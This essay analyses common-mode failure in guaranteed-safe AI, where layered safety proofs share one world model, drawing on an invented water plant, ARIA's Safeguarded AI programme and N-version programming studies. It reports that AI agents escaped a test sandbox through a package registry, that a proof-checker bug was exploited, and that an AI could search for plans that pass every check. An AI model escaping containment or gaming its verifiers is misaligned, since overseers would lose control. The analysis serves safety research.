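# Common-mode failure when every layer of an AI safety specification is checked against one world model

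## What a safety proof assumes about the world

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling advanced AI systems by mathematical proof. Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour, but it cannot rule it out in untested cases. Under these proposals, an AI system's output, such as a plan, a program or a set of commands to machinery, therefore takes effect only if a checking procedure can establish that the consequences are acceptable.

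*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds this check from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability of a violation. Because the proof is relative to the world model, a proof about chemicals in a tank is strictly a proof about the equations somebody wrote to describe the tank.

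A developer can ask for several such proofs, so that one specification catches what another misses. How much protection this adds depends on what the proofs have in common. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several safeguards fail together from one shared cause, and a world model that every proof relies on could be such a cause.

### From the model to the world

A little notation makes the dependence exact. Let $a$ be an output of the AI system, $M(a)$ the set of all courses of events that the world model allows after $a$, and $\varphi$ the set of courses of events that the specification accepts. The verifier proves

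$$M(a) \subseteq \varphi.$$

Let $W(a)$ be the set of courses of events that could really follow $a$. The people near the machinery want $W(a) \subseteq \varphi$. The proof establishes this only under the further premise that $W(a) \subseteq M(a)$, meaning that whatever can happen in the world can also happen in the model. A world model that satisfies this premise is a sound overapproximation, which may also allow behaviours the real world cannot show.

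A world model can be vague and still be sound. A flood model that puts tomorrow's river level only "somewhere under four metres" is sound if the river does stay under four metres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model would list a set of ways a person might act, and the verifier would have to check the specification against every one of them. But a model that allows more courses of events makes the verifier reject more harmless outputs, and if the model allows everything, the verifier can't certify any useful output.

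Now suppose the developer writes three specifications. A layer is a specification together with the check that enforces it. Some layers are generic backstops, meant to rule out a broad class of catastrophe whatever the task. Others are task properties, which a developer writes for one deployment. The verifier proves $M(a) \subseteq \varphi_1$, $M(a) \subseteq \varphi_2$ and $M(a) \subseteq \varphi_3$, which is logically equivalent to proving that $M(a)$ lies inside the overlap of all three. Carrying any of these conclusions over to the world again requires $W(a) \subseteq M(a)$, so all three depend on the same premise. If that premise is false, the conclusions may still be true, since an output can be harmless for reasons that no proof covered, but the proofs no longer give us a reason to believe them.

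Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A policy with a valid proof then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this bound is about 99% if $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000, and about 37% if $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000. Adding a second and third specification does not change these bounds, because all three proofs rely on the same model being right at every step. If the safeguards were independent, the probability of all of them failing would be the product of their individual failure probabilities, but this calculation gives no reason to assume independence.

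### Faulty proofs, missing harms and modelling errors

A certified output can turn out dangerous for reasons other than a wrong world model. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, name four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not establish. The verifier must accept only genuine proofs, the mathematical theory behind it must be free of contradiction, the formal definition of safety must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must fit the deployed system. For the study of layers, these reduce to three sources of failure, because an unsound verifier and a contradictory theory both produce a faulty proof.

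Proof checkers sometimes accept faulty proofs. Lean is a widely used program for writing and checking formal proofs, and its kernel is the small core that does the checking. According to the computer-security site Openwall (2026), a repository appeared on 25 July 2026 with a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. The July release notes of Lean (2026) attribute this to a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement. Nanoda did not have that bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that one crafted proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in Nanoda. The September notes of Lean (2026) list three more soundness problems found by AI adversarial testing. A second checker is still the natural remedy for a faulty proof, but the Collatz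 episode shows that two checkers with different flaws can fail on the same input if someone searches for such an input.

A specification can also omit a harm. If the only requirement on a water-treatment system concerns the chlorine in the water, fumes in the pump room don't violate it. Layering addresses this directly, because another specification can cover what the earlier one left out. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using several specifications because adequate ones are hard to write. Layering doesn't protect against a faulty proof, however, when one verifier checks every layer.

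A safety proof does not cover modelling errors, which are differences between the world model and the world that can change whether an outcome counts as safe. A backstop against toxic gas cannot stop a release that the model never predicts. The model can also be verified to a degree. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes world models written as readable programs that reproduce a declared set of rules exactly. The paper acknowledges that this verification only moves the gap between model and world into the specification and into the link between the program's symbols and the things they stand for. Kang and Kim similarly argue from logic that no derivation inside the system can show that this link is wrong. People can judge it only from outside, by comparing the model with what they have deployed.

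### Kinds of modelling error

The model and the world can come apart in several places:

- A missing variable. A model of a pipe tracks flow and pressure but has no term for temperature, so in the model the pipe cannot freeze.
- Wrong dynamics. A traffic model describes drivers who have just met their first autonomous cars, and people start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.
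- Wrong starting conditions. The laws of physics are correct, but whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells, and the model starts from the wrong facts.
- A missing channel of influence. A model of a sealed computing environment treats the package registry as a place to fetch software, while the real registry can also send requests to other servers.
- A concept tied to the wrong physical states. The model counts as "harm" only the symptoms that people show during an exposure, so an injury that appears the next day is not harm.

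In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped an isolated test environment through its package registry and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The environment had passed its tests, but nobody had proved it was secure. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same model of the registry would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

An error in how the world model defines a concept can look like a defect in the specification. The sentence "nobody comes to harm" may be exactly what its author wanted, while the model ties "harm" to the wrong events. Several layers may use the same word and so share the error. If a developer writes separate rules about harm to workers, customers and neighbours but defines "harm" once for all of them, a mistake in that definition affects all three rules.

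### An invented water plant

An invented plant that makes drinking water serves as the example here. It disinfects the water with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of household bleach) and adjusts its acidity with sulfuric acid. An AI system writes the dosing schedule, which sets which valves open, which pumps run, and when. The developer asks for three layers. The task property requires the chlorine level in the treated water to stay within its limits. One generic backstop requires that nobody is exposed to toxic gas, and another that operators can always stop the plant. All the proofs use one world model, which covers the tanks, pipes, pumps, valves and wiring. It also includes an ozone generator, the only source of toxic gas its builders thought of. In the model, acid that reaches the hypochlorite tank only dilutes the contents, when it would actually release chlorine gas.

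A world model can lack a fact found in safety manuals, such as that hypochlorite and acid react to release toxic gas. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Annex D Results of Incident Review* lists several accidents of this type, including one in Somerset in 1989 in which a tanker driver connected to the wrong pipe and discharged hydrochloric acid into a hypochlorite tank. WorkSafe Queensland's *Chemical reaction exposes worker to toxic gas* describes a man who, according to initial findings, pumped hypochlorite into a tank of sulfuric acid during water treatment.

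Suppose the system proposes flushing a line that both chemicals share, using a valve sequence that lets acid run back into the hypochlorite tank. In the model, the hypochlorite weakens slightly, the dosing pump runs slightly longer, the chlorine level stays in range, no ozone escapes, and the stop button works. The verifier correctly applies the model and certifies the schedule under all three layers.

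In the plant, chlorine comes out of the tank and people breathe it, so the gas backstop has failed. The proof of the task property no longer holds either, because it relied on a prediction of the hypochlorite's strength, and the reaction uses hypochlorite up. The treated water may still receive enough, but the proof no longer shows that it will. The stop property may well still hold. Its proof shows that the signal from the button travels through the wiring to the valves and closes them. This doesn't depend on what is in the tank, and the model is right about the wiring.

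The modellers could repair the other two proofs by adding the reaction between acid and hypochlorite, and the verifier would then reject the schedule. But similar omissions could remain. *Chlorine Mishap Sends 50 Water Treatment Workers To Hospital* (Chawaga, 2019) reports that hypochlorite was mixed with ferric sulfate at a drinking-water plant in Alabama. Ferric sulfate is a treatment chemical that a modeller might not have classed as an acid. A sound overapproximation would assume that any liquid not known to be safe to mix with hypochlorite might release all the chlorine the tank could yield. This would still not protect against mistakes about how the plant is connected. Irish Water's *Inadvertent Mixing of Incompatible Chemicals* (2024) describes a contractor who thought an unlabelled pipe was connected to the hypochlorite tank, when it led to a disused acid tank. A model with perfect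 chemistry but the same mistake about the pipe would have predicted no reaction.

The stop property needed no repair, and the notation shows why. If a specification $\varphi_i$ concerns only certain quantities, its proof does not need the whole premise $W(a) \subseteq M(a)$. Write $\pi_i$ for the operation that keeps those quantities and discards the rest. It is then enough that

$$\pi_i(W(a)) \subseteq \pi_i(M(a)),$$

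that is, that the model allows every course those quantities can really take. The predictions about gas in the air and about chlorine in the water both pass through the chemistry of the tank. The prediction that a valve closes does not. Layers share a failure only so far as they use the same part of the model.

It is easy to misjudge which part of the world model a layer uses. On 21 October 2016, a delivery driver at a starch plant in Atchison, Kansas, connected a sulfuric acid hose to the hypochlorite fill line. About 4,000 gallons of acid mixed with 5,850 gallons of hypochlorite, and more than 140 people sought medical attention. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated, and its *Key Lessons for Preventing Inadvertent Mixing During Chemical Unloading Operations* (2017) describes two emergency stop buttons, one of them in the control room. Gas from the mixture entered that room and drove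 the operators out before they could press either button. The buttons would not have ended the release anyway, because they did not control the unloading line. A stop property that means "if somebody presses the button, the valves close" depends on valves and wiring. If it means "the operators can stop the plant", it also depends on whether they can breathe where the button is, and therefore on chemistry that the invented model leaves out.

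The plant's other defences had the same blind spot. Its air monitors measured two other chemicals but not chlorine. The control room had higher air pressure than the indoor process area, which protected it against gas from inside the building, but one of its air intakes was beside the outdoor tanks. The unloading procedures are the closest parallel to layers that share a premise. The starch plant's procedure required its operator to verify the hose connection, and the delivery company's procedure required its driver to make sure the acid would go into the correct vessel. Neither did so. An operator told the investigators that with only one line unlocked, a driver could connect only to that line, and CSB concluded that the driver had probably reasoned the same way. But the cap on the hypochlorite line had lost a metal ring and could not be locked.

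## The layered specifications proposed for guaranteed-safe AI

Researchers who propose guaranteed-safe AI recommend using several safeguards at once. Whether these can all fail together depends on which world model each one uses, and the proposals differ on this.

Under the definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee can come from a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models, and a developer has the same three options for the specification. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate those effects. Formally, a guaranteed-safe system consists of a policy $\pi$ (the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions), a world model $m$, a specification $\psi$, and a verifier that computes or estimates the value $\psi(\pi, m)$. The definition does not require a separate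 model for each specification, so a developer can add specifications $\psi_2$ and $\psi_3$ and evaluate both with the same $m$.

The choice between a set and a distribution matters when a danger appears in only a few of the models. Suppose the engineers of the invented water plant hold 100 models, and only one includes the reaction between acid and hypochlorite. If the verifier must show that a dosing schedule is acceptable under every model, that one model blocks the schedule. If the verifier instead uses a distribution that gives each model equal weight, it computes a 1% chance of a gas release, and whether the schedule passes depends on the specification's limit. If none of the 100 models includes the reaction, the verifier certifies the schedule under both methods.

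Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. The right-hand column below gives the premise that all layers share when they use a single model at that level.

| Level | World model | Shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the implementation | The deployment resembles the training data |
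| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | The simulator predicts correctly, including in new situations |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking that it gives enough credence to known human-made models | Something close to the truth is among the models it considers likely |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts overlooked nothing relevant |
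| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws and the starting conditions are right |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None about the world |

The ranking measures a model's quality, not the number of separate models, so ten specifications proved against one Level 4 model all still depend on that model.

A Level 5 specification does not depend on the shared premise, because it holds in every possible world, including the actual one. Few useful specifications meet this standard. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier without a world model can check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what those outputs cause. At the water plant, a verifier could prove at Level 5 that the controller never commands the acid valve and the hypochlorite valve to open together, but not that nobody breathes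 toxic gas. The valve rule would prevent some gas releases, but an engineer who did not know about the reaction would have little reason to write it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system, for example Level 5 for sensors and weaker models for social phenomena. This helps some layers more than others. A generic backstop is a claim about outcomes, often a wide range of them, so it usually needs a broader model of the surroundings than a task property does. The layers meant to catch unforeseen trouble may therefore be the most exposed to modelling error.

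### What a shared model does to the arithmetic

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system's failure back to combinations of component failures, so that engineers can calculate how likely it is. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees when discussing testing. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$, and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. The paper's examples are a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar, and a group of different AI models that screen inputs for malicious requests. Independence is at least partly plausible for sensors that work on different physical principles, but much less so for several proofs that use one world model.

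An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this condition. A layer misses when it passes a dangerous output. Suppose the world model is wrong about the output with probability 0.02. If the model is right, each layer misses with probability 0.01, for instance because its specification omits the harm or its proof is faulty. If the model is wrong, each layer misses with probability 0.6 rather than 1, because a layer may not use the part of the model that contains the error, as with the stop button at the water plant. Suppose also that the layers miss independently of one another once we know whether the model is right.

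Each layer then misses with probability

$$0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.0218.$$

An engineer who knew only this rate and assumed independence would put the joint failure probability of three layers at $0.0218^3$, or about 0.00001. The true value is

$$0.98 \times 0.01^3 + 0.02 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.0043,$$

which is some 417 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the second term, where the model is wrong. The reason is that one miss makes another more likely. If we learn that one layer has missed, the probability that the model is wrong jumps from 2% to 55%, and the probability that the next layer also misses rises from about 2% to about 33%.

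Adding layers reduces the joint failure probability slowly. The table gives this probability for one to four layers. Its last column covers a worse error, which makes every layer fail whenever the world model is wrong.

| Layers | Prediction from independence | Each layer misses with probability 0.6 if the model is wrong | Every layer misses if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0218 | 0.0218 | 0.0298 |
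| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0073 | 0.0201 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.0043 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 0.0000002 | 0.0026 | 0.0200 |

A fourth layer lowers the joint failure probability only from 0.0043 to about 0.0026. It would take fifteen layers to reach the probability calculated for three independent layers. Halving the probability that the world model is wrong, from 0.02 to 0.01, lowers the joint failure probability for three layers to 0.0022, which is better than adding a fourth layer. If the error makes every layer miss, the joint failure probability cannot fall below 0.02, however many layers are added.

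The example's figures of 0.02 and 0.6 would be hard to estimate for a real system, because doing so requires knowing how often the model is wrong in ways nobody has noticed. The example may also overstate the benefit of layering, because it treats dangerous outputs as random. An AI system that searches many plans for one that passes every check may be more likely than chance to find plans on which the model is wrong.

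Dalrymple and colleagues allow for modelling error over $n$ steps with the expression $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which corresponds to the last column. It does not count cases where a layer happens to work despite the error. With one step and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.98, however many specifications the developer has proved.

A developer can reduce $n$ by verifying a system for a limited period and moving it to a safe mode unless it passes a new verification, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. If $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000, the bound is about 99% for ten steps and about 37% for a thousand. But a hundred consecutive ten-step periods add up to a thousand steps, so the bound over all of them is again 37%. The shorter period helps over the long run only if people use the pauses to compare the model with what happened and correct it.

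### How much of the model the backstops share

In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous car, the backup system has its own world models. The main driving system has to satisfy a rulebook, a set of prioritized rules, in the scenarios its world model covers. This model includes the car's other components, nearby people and objects, the weather and the time of day. Run-time monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, the backup takes over and has to satisfy only a smaller core specification. Its world models make weaker assumptions about the operating environment. For example, the main model might assume that pedestrians keep to walking pace, while the backup's model allows them to run in any direction.

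Weaker assumptions do not make the two models independent. Suppose the backup's model allows everything the main model allows, and more. Then the backup's model can be wrong only when the main model is also wrong, so the probability that both are wrong is the probability that the backup's model is wrong. If the main model is wrong 2% of the time and the backup's model 0.2% of the time, both are wrong 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.004% if they were independent. The backup still reduces this source of joint failure tenfold, but the whole reduction comes from the weaker assumptions, not from having a second model.

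Both models also describe the same car, so if both overestimate how quickly the brakes respond, the proofs of the core specification and the rulebook both fail. The backup also works only if the monitor triggers it, and the monitor relies on the car's sensors. The two proofs therefore still share their premises about the vehicle, while their premises about traffic and weather are partly separate.

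The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has tried to turn such ideas into working tools. The founding document of its programme, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help build a mathematical model of the parts of the world that matter to the task. Developers would then define both the safety criteria and success at the task in terms of this model. Teams of people would have to audit the model because it is the root of trust for the whole certification.

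Backstops and task properties therefore share the entire model in this design. They can also share definitions, since developers can express a concept such as "injured" in the same language as the dynamics. Dalrymple also plans a backup policy, which would sacrifice performance for stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations. The backup would act differently, but that does not by itself give it a second model. A chemical reaction missing from the audited model would also be missing from the backup's proof.

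Dalrymple, who also writes as davidad, has described the programme as largely replacing a draft he published under that name in December 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates learning a world model and eliciting what people want from planning, and separates planning from acting in real time. The proposal depends on several hypotheses. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis holds that people can train a world model that is accurate enough about the critical dynamics and that human experts also understand. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis holds that there is a set of features of the courses of events in this model, each understandable to people and taking values of zero or less, such that humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe if all the features stay near zero. A value far below zero signals trouble.

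The hypothesis is attractive because nobody would have to write down everything that people value. Dalrymple has compared this to hearing. Even if you know nothing about music, you can be confident that it won't damage your ears if it stays below 80 decibels. But somebody still has to predict how loud it will be at your ear. Likewise, the safety features are features of the courses of events that the model describes, so the deontic hypothesis presupposes the scientific one. The task properties refer to the same model, which is also the central planner's only source of information. In this architecture, the backstops therefore share every modelling premise with the task.

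Restricting the planner to a world model that omits the reaction between acid and hypochlorite prevents it from deliberately using that reaction to harm anyone. But the planner also has no reason to avoid the reaction, and may cause it by accident.

davidad does not intend the model to be a single precise prediction. It would use credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions, so that it amounts to a large class of models. A commenter who summarised the plan under the post put the hope concretely: for every dangerous plan, at least one model in the set should show the danger. The same commenter warned that whatever can find a policy satisfying the theorem also puts adversarial pressure on it. Convexity means that the set includes every mixture of its members. This does not help with a missing reaction. If every model gives a release of chlorine gas probability zero,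 so does every mixture of them.

The plan includes a way to look for such gaps. Some AI services would generate scenarios that the current model allows but people would find very surprising. For the water plant, such a service might show a reviewer acid flowing into the hypochlorite tank with no effect beyond dilution. A chemist would object at once, but someone who did not know the chemistry would probably accept it, so the method depends on which reviewer sees which prediction.

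Dalrymple and colleagues summarise Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal for provably compliant systems as a hierarchy of specifications that goes down to the physical hardware. The hierarchy includes hardware because attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines that ran them. At the bottom are relatively simple devices, such as sensors, memory and microprocessors, that are proved from physics to meet their specifications. Those specifications include a protocol that is guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers combine the devices into more complex systems, and verifying a complex system includes verifying its parts.

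Possible backstops in this scheme include AI hardware that works only in a certain place, stops after a set time or can be switched off remotely. Their proofs rely on the same hardware model as every task that runs on the hardware, so an error in that model would affect the whole hierarchy. They do not rely on the models of chemistry, traffic or human behaviour that a task needs. This separates backstops from task properties more cleanly than the other proposals do, but the guarantee is narrower. An off switch guarantees only that the chip stops computing, and the damage may already be under way when somebody presses it.

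### Whether adequate models are available

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that the real world rarely fits the fully specified rules that formal verification needs, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. Even if they did, Dickson argues, it would be very hard to collect models and data about starting conditions that are accurate enough for strong guarantees. In the comments, a reader who is apparently Omohundro, since the comment refers to "Max and my approach", replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems so that verification is possible. This is a good answer for software and chips, but it is weaker for layers about outcomes, which involve systems that nobody designed, such as human lungs and the weather.

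Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why. He also criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for machines that synthesise DNA. As he describes it, the machines would have to prove that their DNA is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

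The strength of this last objection depends on the specification, and specifications that depend less on an uncertain model tend to cover less harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's machines as provably unable to synthesise certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of known sequences, a verifier can compare each order with the list and needs almost no biology, but it would let an unlisted pathogen through. In Dalrymple and colleagues' own DNA-screening example, the world model has to capture the relationship between molecular structure and disease, so the objection applies fully.

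Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the worry that the world may be too complex to model. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on some assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. I find the last argument the least convincing.

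A system can succeed with a plan if it predicts the few things the plan depends on, but the verifier's model has to cover every harmful side effect in a form that people can audit.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the same paper, answered the critics in 2025. She accepts that no model represents the world perfectly, but argues that a guarantee needs a sound model, not an exact one, and that the model does not need complete data about starting conditions. She adds that engineers can often model a system at a convenient level of abstraction. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hardest to model. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The approximation had no certified error bound, but Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when real data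 deviate from it and switch to a backup controller.

Her reply answers part of Dickson's objection. A model can be sound even when knowledge is incomplete, and a wide range may be enough for a proof. But overapproximation helps only where the modeller knows that the model should be imprecise. The robot's engineers knew that the rubber was difficult to model. At the water plant, a cautious modeller might replace the exact strength of the hypochlorite with a range, but however wide the range, the model would not predict chlorine gas because it has no term for it. A model that allowed for every conceivable reaction would be too vague to certify most useful schedules. One commenter raised the same problem for a harder case, asking how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

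Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, dismissed the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. He is right that the word "guarantee" is too strong, but a proof and a monitor can be used together without contradiction. The proof shows that an output is safe if the model is sound, and the monitor checks for evidence that the model is unsound. Monitoring adds protection only if the error shows up early enough to act and in something the sensors measure; the air monitors at the starch plant in Atchison, for example, did not measure chlorine.

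Hatfield-Dodds also said that he did not find papers or posts compelling and would like to see a demonstration project. ARIA's programme was the obvious place to look for one.

### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple's original plan for the programme favoured starting with applications where scientists already agree on the basic mechanisms and can measure what they need, and where the difficulty is mainly the number of components. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. This selection avoids much of Dickson's objection, at least for the first demonstrations, but success there would provide little evidence about whether the approach works in fields where the science is incomplete.

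The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped selecting a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. Advanced AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. The programme would instead broaden its mathematical toolkit. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

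The new plan followed in May 2026, with Ammann as programme director. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million meant for machine learning has gone to the toolkit, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Engineers wrote much of what a world model of software has to describe, so they have a better chance of getting the model right. For fields such as climate science and epidemiology, Ammann expects the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, although a consistent model can still omit the reaction that matters.

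She also writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs and make them easier to obtain, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people therefore need to audit carefully. The three-layer calculation illustrates why. Even if better proofs and specifications reduced each layer's probability of missing under a correct model from 0.01 to zero, the joint failure probability would still be $0.02 \times 0.6^3$, or about 0.0043.

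The toolkit is supposed to help with this audit by showing people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and run-time monitoring would add a further defence. Ammann also wants teams to be able to build on components verified by other organisations, which would give more people a reason to examine each component. But if they all overlook the same modelling error, every proof that relies on that component contains it, including proofs by teams that have never worked together.

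## Twenty-seven programs written from one specification

People can make the same mistake even when they share no components and never speak to each other. In the 1980s, software engineers began to measure how often this happens, because it affects how reliable N-version programming is. In this method, several people separately write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's result. If the programs fail independently, a majority should fail far less often than a single program. Airbus was already running two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310 aircraft.

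In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. The specification came from an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities found there.

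Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The set differed for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values with those of a reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. Because each input represented an unusual radar event, they estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of use.

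The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

To see how many coincident failures independence would allow, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. The probability that no program fails on an input is $P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i)$, and the probability that exactly one fails is $P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j)$. Two or more therefore fail with probability $P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$. If $K$ is the number of coincident failures on $n$ inputs, the statistic

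$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}$$

should be close to zero. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51. Working backwards from this value, independence predicts about 126 coincident failures, a tenth of the number they observed.

The published counts also show how groups of programs performed. The table below averages over all 351 pairs and all 2,925 groups of three.

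| Event | Observed, per million inputs | Predicted from independence |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
| Both programs of a pair fail | 13 | 0.36 |
| All three programs of a group fail | 1.1 | 0.00016 |
| At least two of three fail, so the majority is wrong | 37 | 1.1 |

A dangerous output gets past a set of safety layers only if every layer misses it, so the rows in which all programs fail are the closest parallel. Three programs failed together about 7,000 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Adding a third program to a pair still cut joint failures roughly twelvefold. Part of this reduction came from the six programs that never failed, because more than half of the groups of three contained at least one of them.

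### Common mistakes and common failures

One university's teaching does not explain the excess of shared failures. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these faults involved two or more programs. One such fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect that three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is zero if the other two lie on the same side and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on each of those 37 occasions.

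Programs can also share a fault without often failing together, so counting shared faults is a poor substitute for counting shared failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which a computer's rounding makes false in borderline cases. The fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found programs that failed together because of apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the code.

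This distinction mattered in the dispute that followed. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had produced different results. In one, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language, and only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

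Knight and Leveson replied convincingly that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, and that the UCLA researchers had published neither failure rates nor a test of independence. They also cited a NASA study that tested independence and rejected it. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues describe that study, in which sixty programmers from four universities developed twenty versions of an aerospace application. Knight took part, but so did Kelly, one of the critics.

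Joseph also called the 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure wasn't sufficient for such software, but pointed out that the students had tested their programs beforehand and that the average failure rate was only 0.0007. More testing might not have removed the correlation, because a tester who overlooks the same case as the programmer won't write a test for it. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures.

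Joseph also objected that two programs defeat a vote only if they produce similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no usable result has also failed, and that voting on each output value separately had not changed their results. The objection is weak for safety layers, because layers that pass the same dangerous output have all given the same wrong answer.

The critics had a better point about scale. The specification was six pages long, the programs averaged 554 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA program was small too, and that its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that it left little room for diversity. They had always limited their conclusion to this one application. The size of the effect seems to depend on how the programmers work.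 *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites later research by Cai and others in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced the number of coincident failures.

An engineer who believes that a particular set of programs fail independently would need to measure that independence, which is impractical for very reliable systems. American regulators accept a critical aircraft failure no more than about once in a billion hours, or some 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to make it an axiom.

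### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect coincident failures. In their model, two programs are drawn at random from a large population of programs that people might write from one specification. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on input $x$, so harder inputs have a higher $q(x)$.

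Because nobody copies from anybody else, the two programs fail independently on any particular input, and the probability that both fail on $x$ is $q(x)^2$. Now average over the inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs, and write $E$ for this average. The probability that both programs fail is

$$E[q^2] = E[q]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, two programs drawn this way fail together more often than independence predicts, even though their authors worked in complete isolation.

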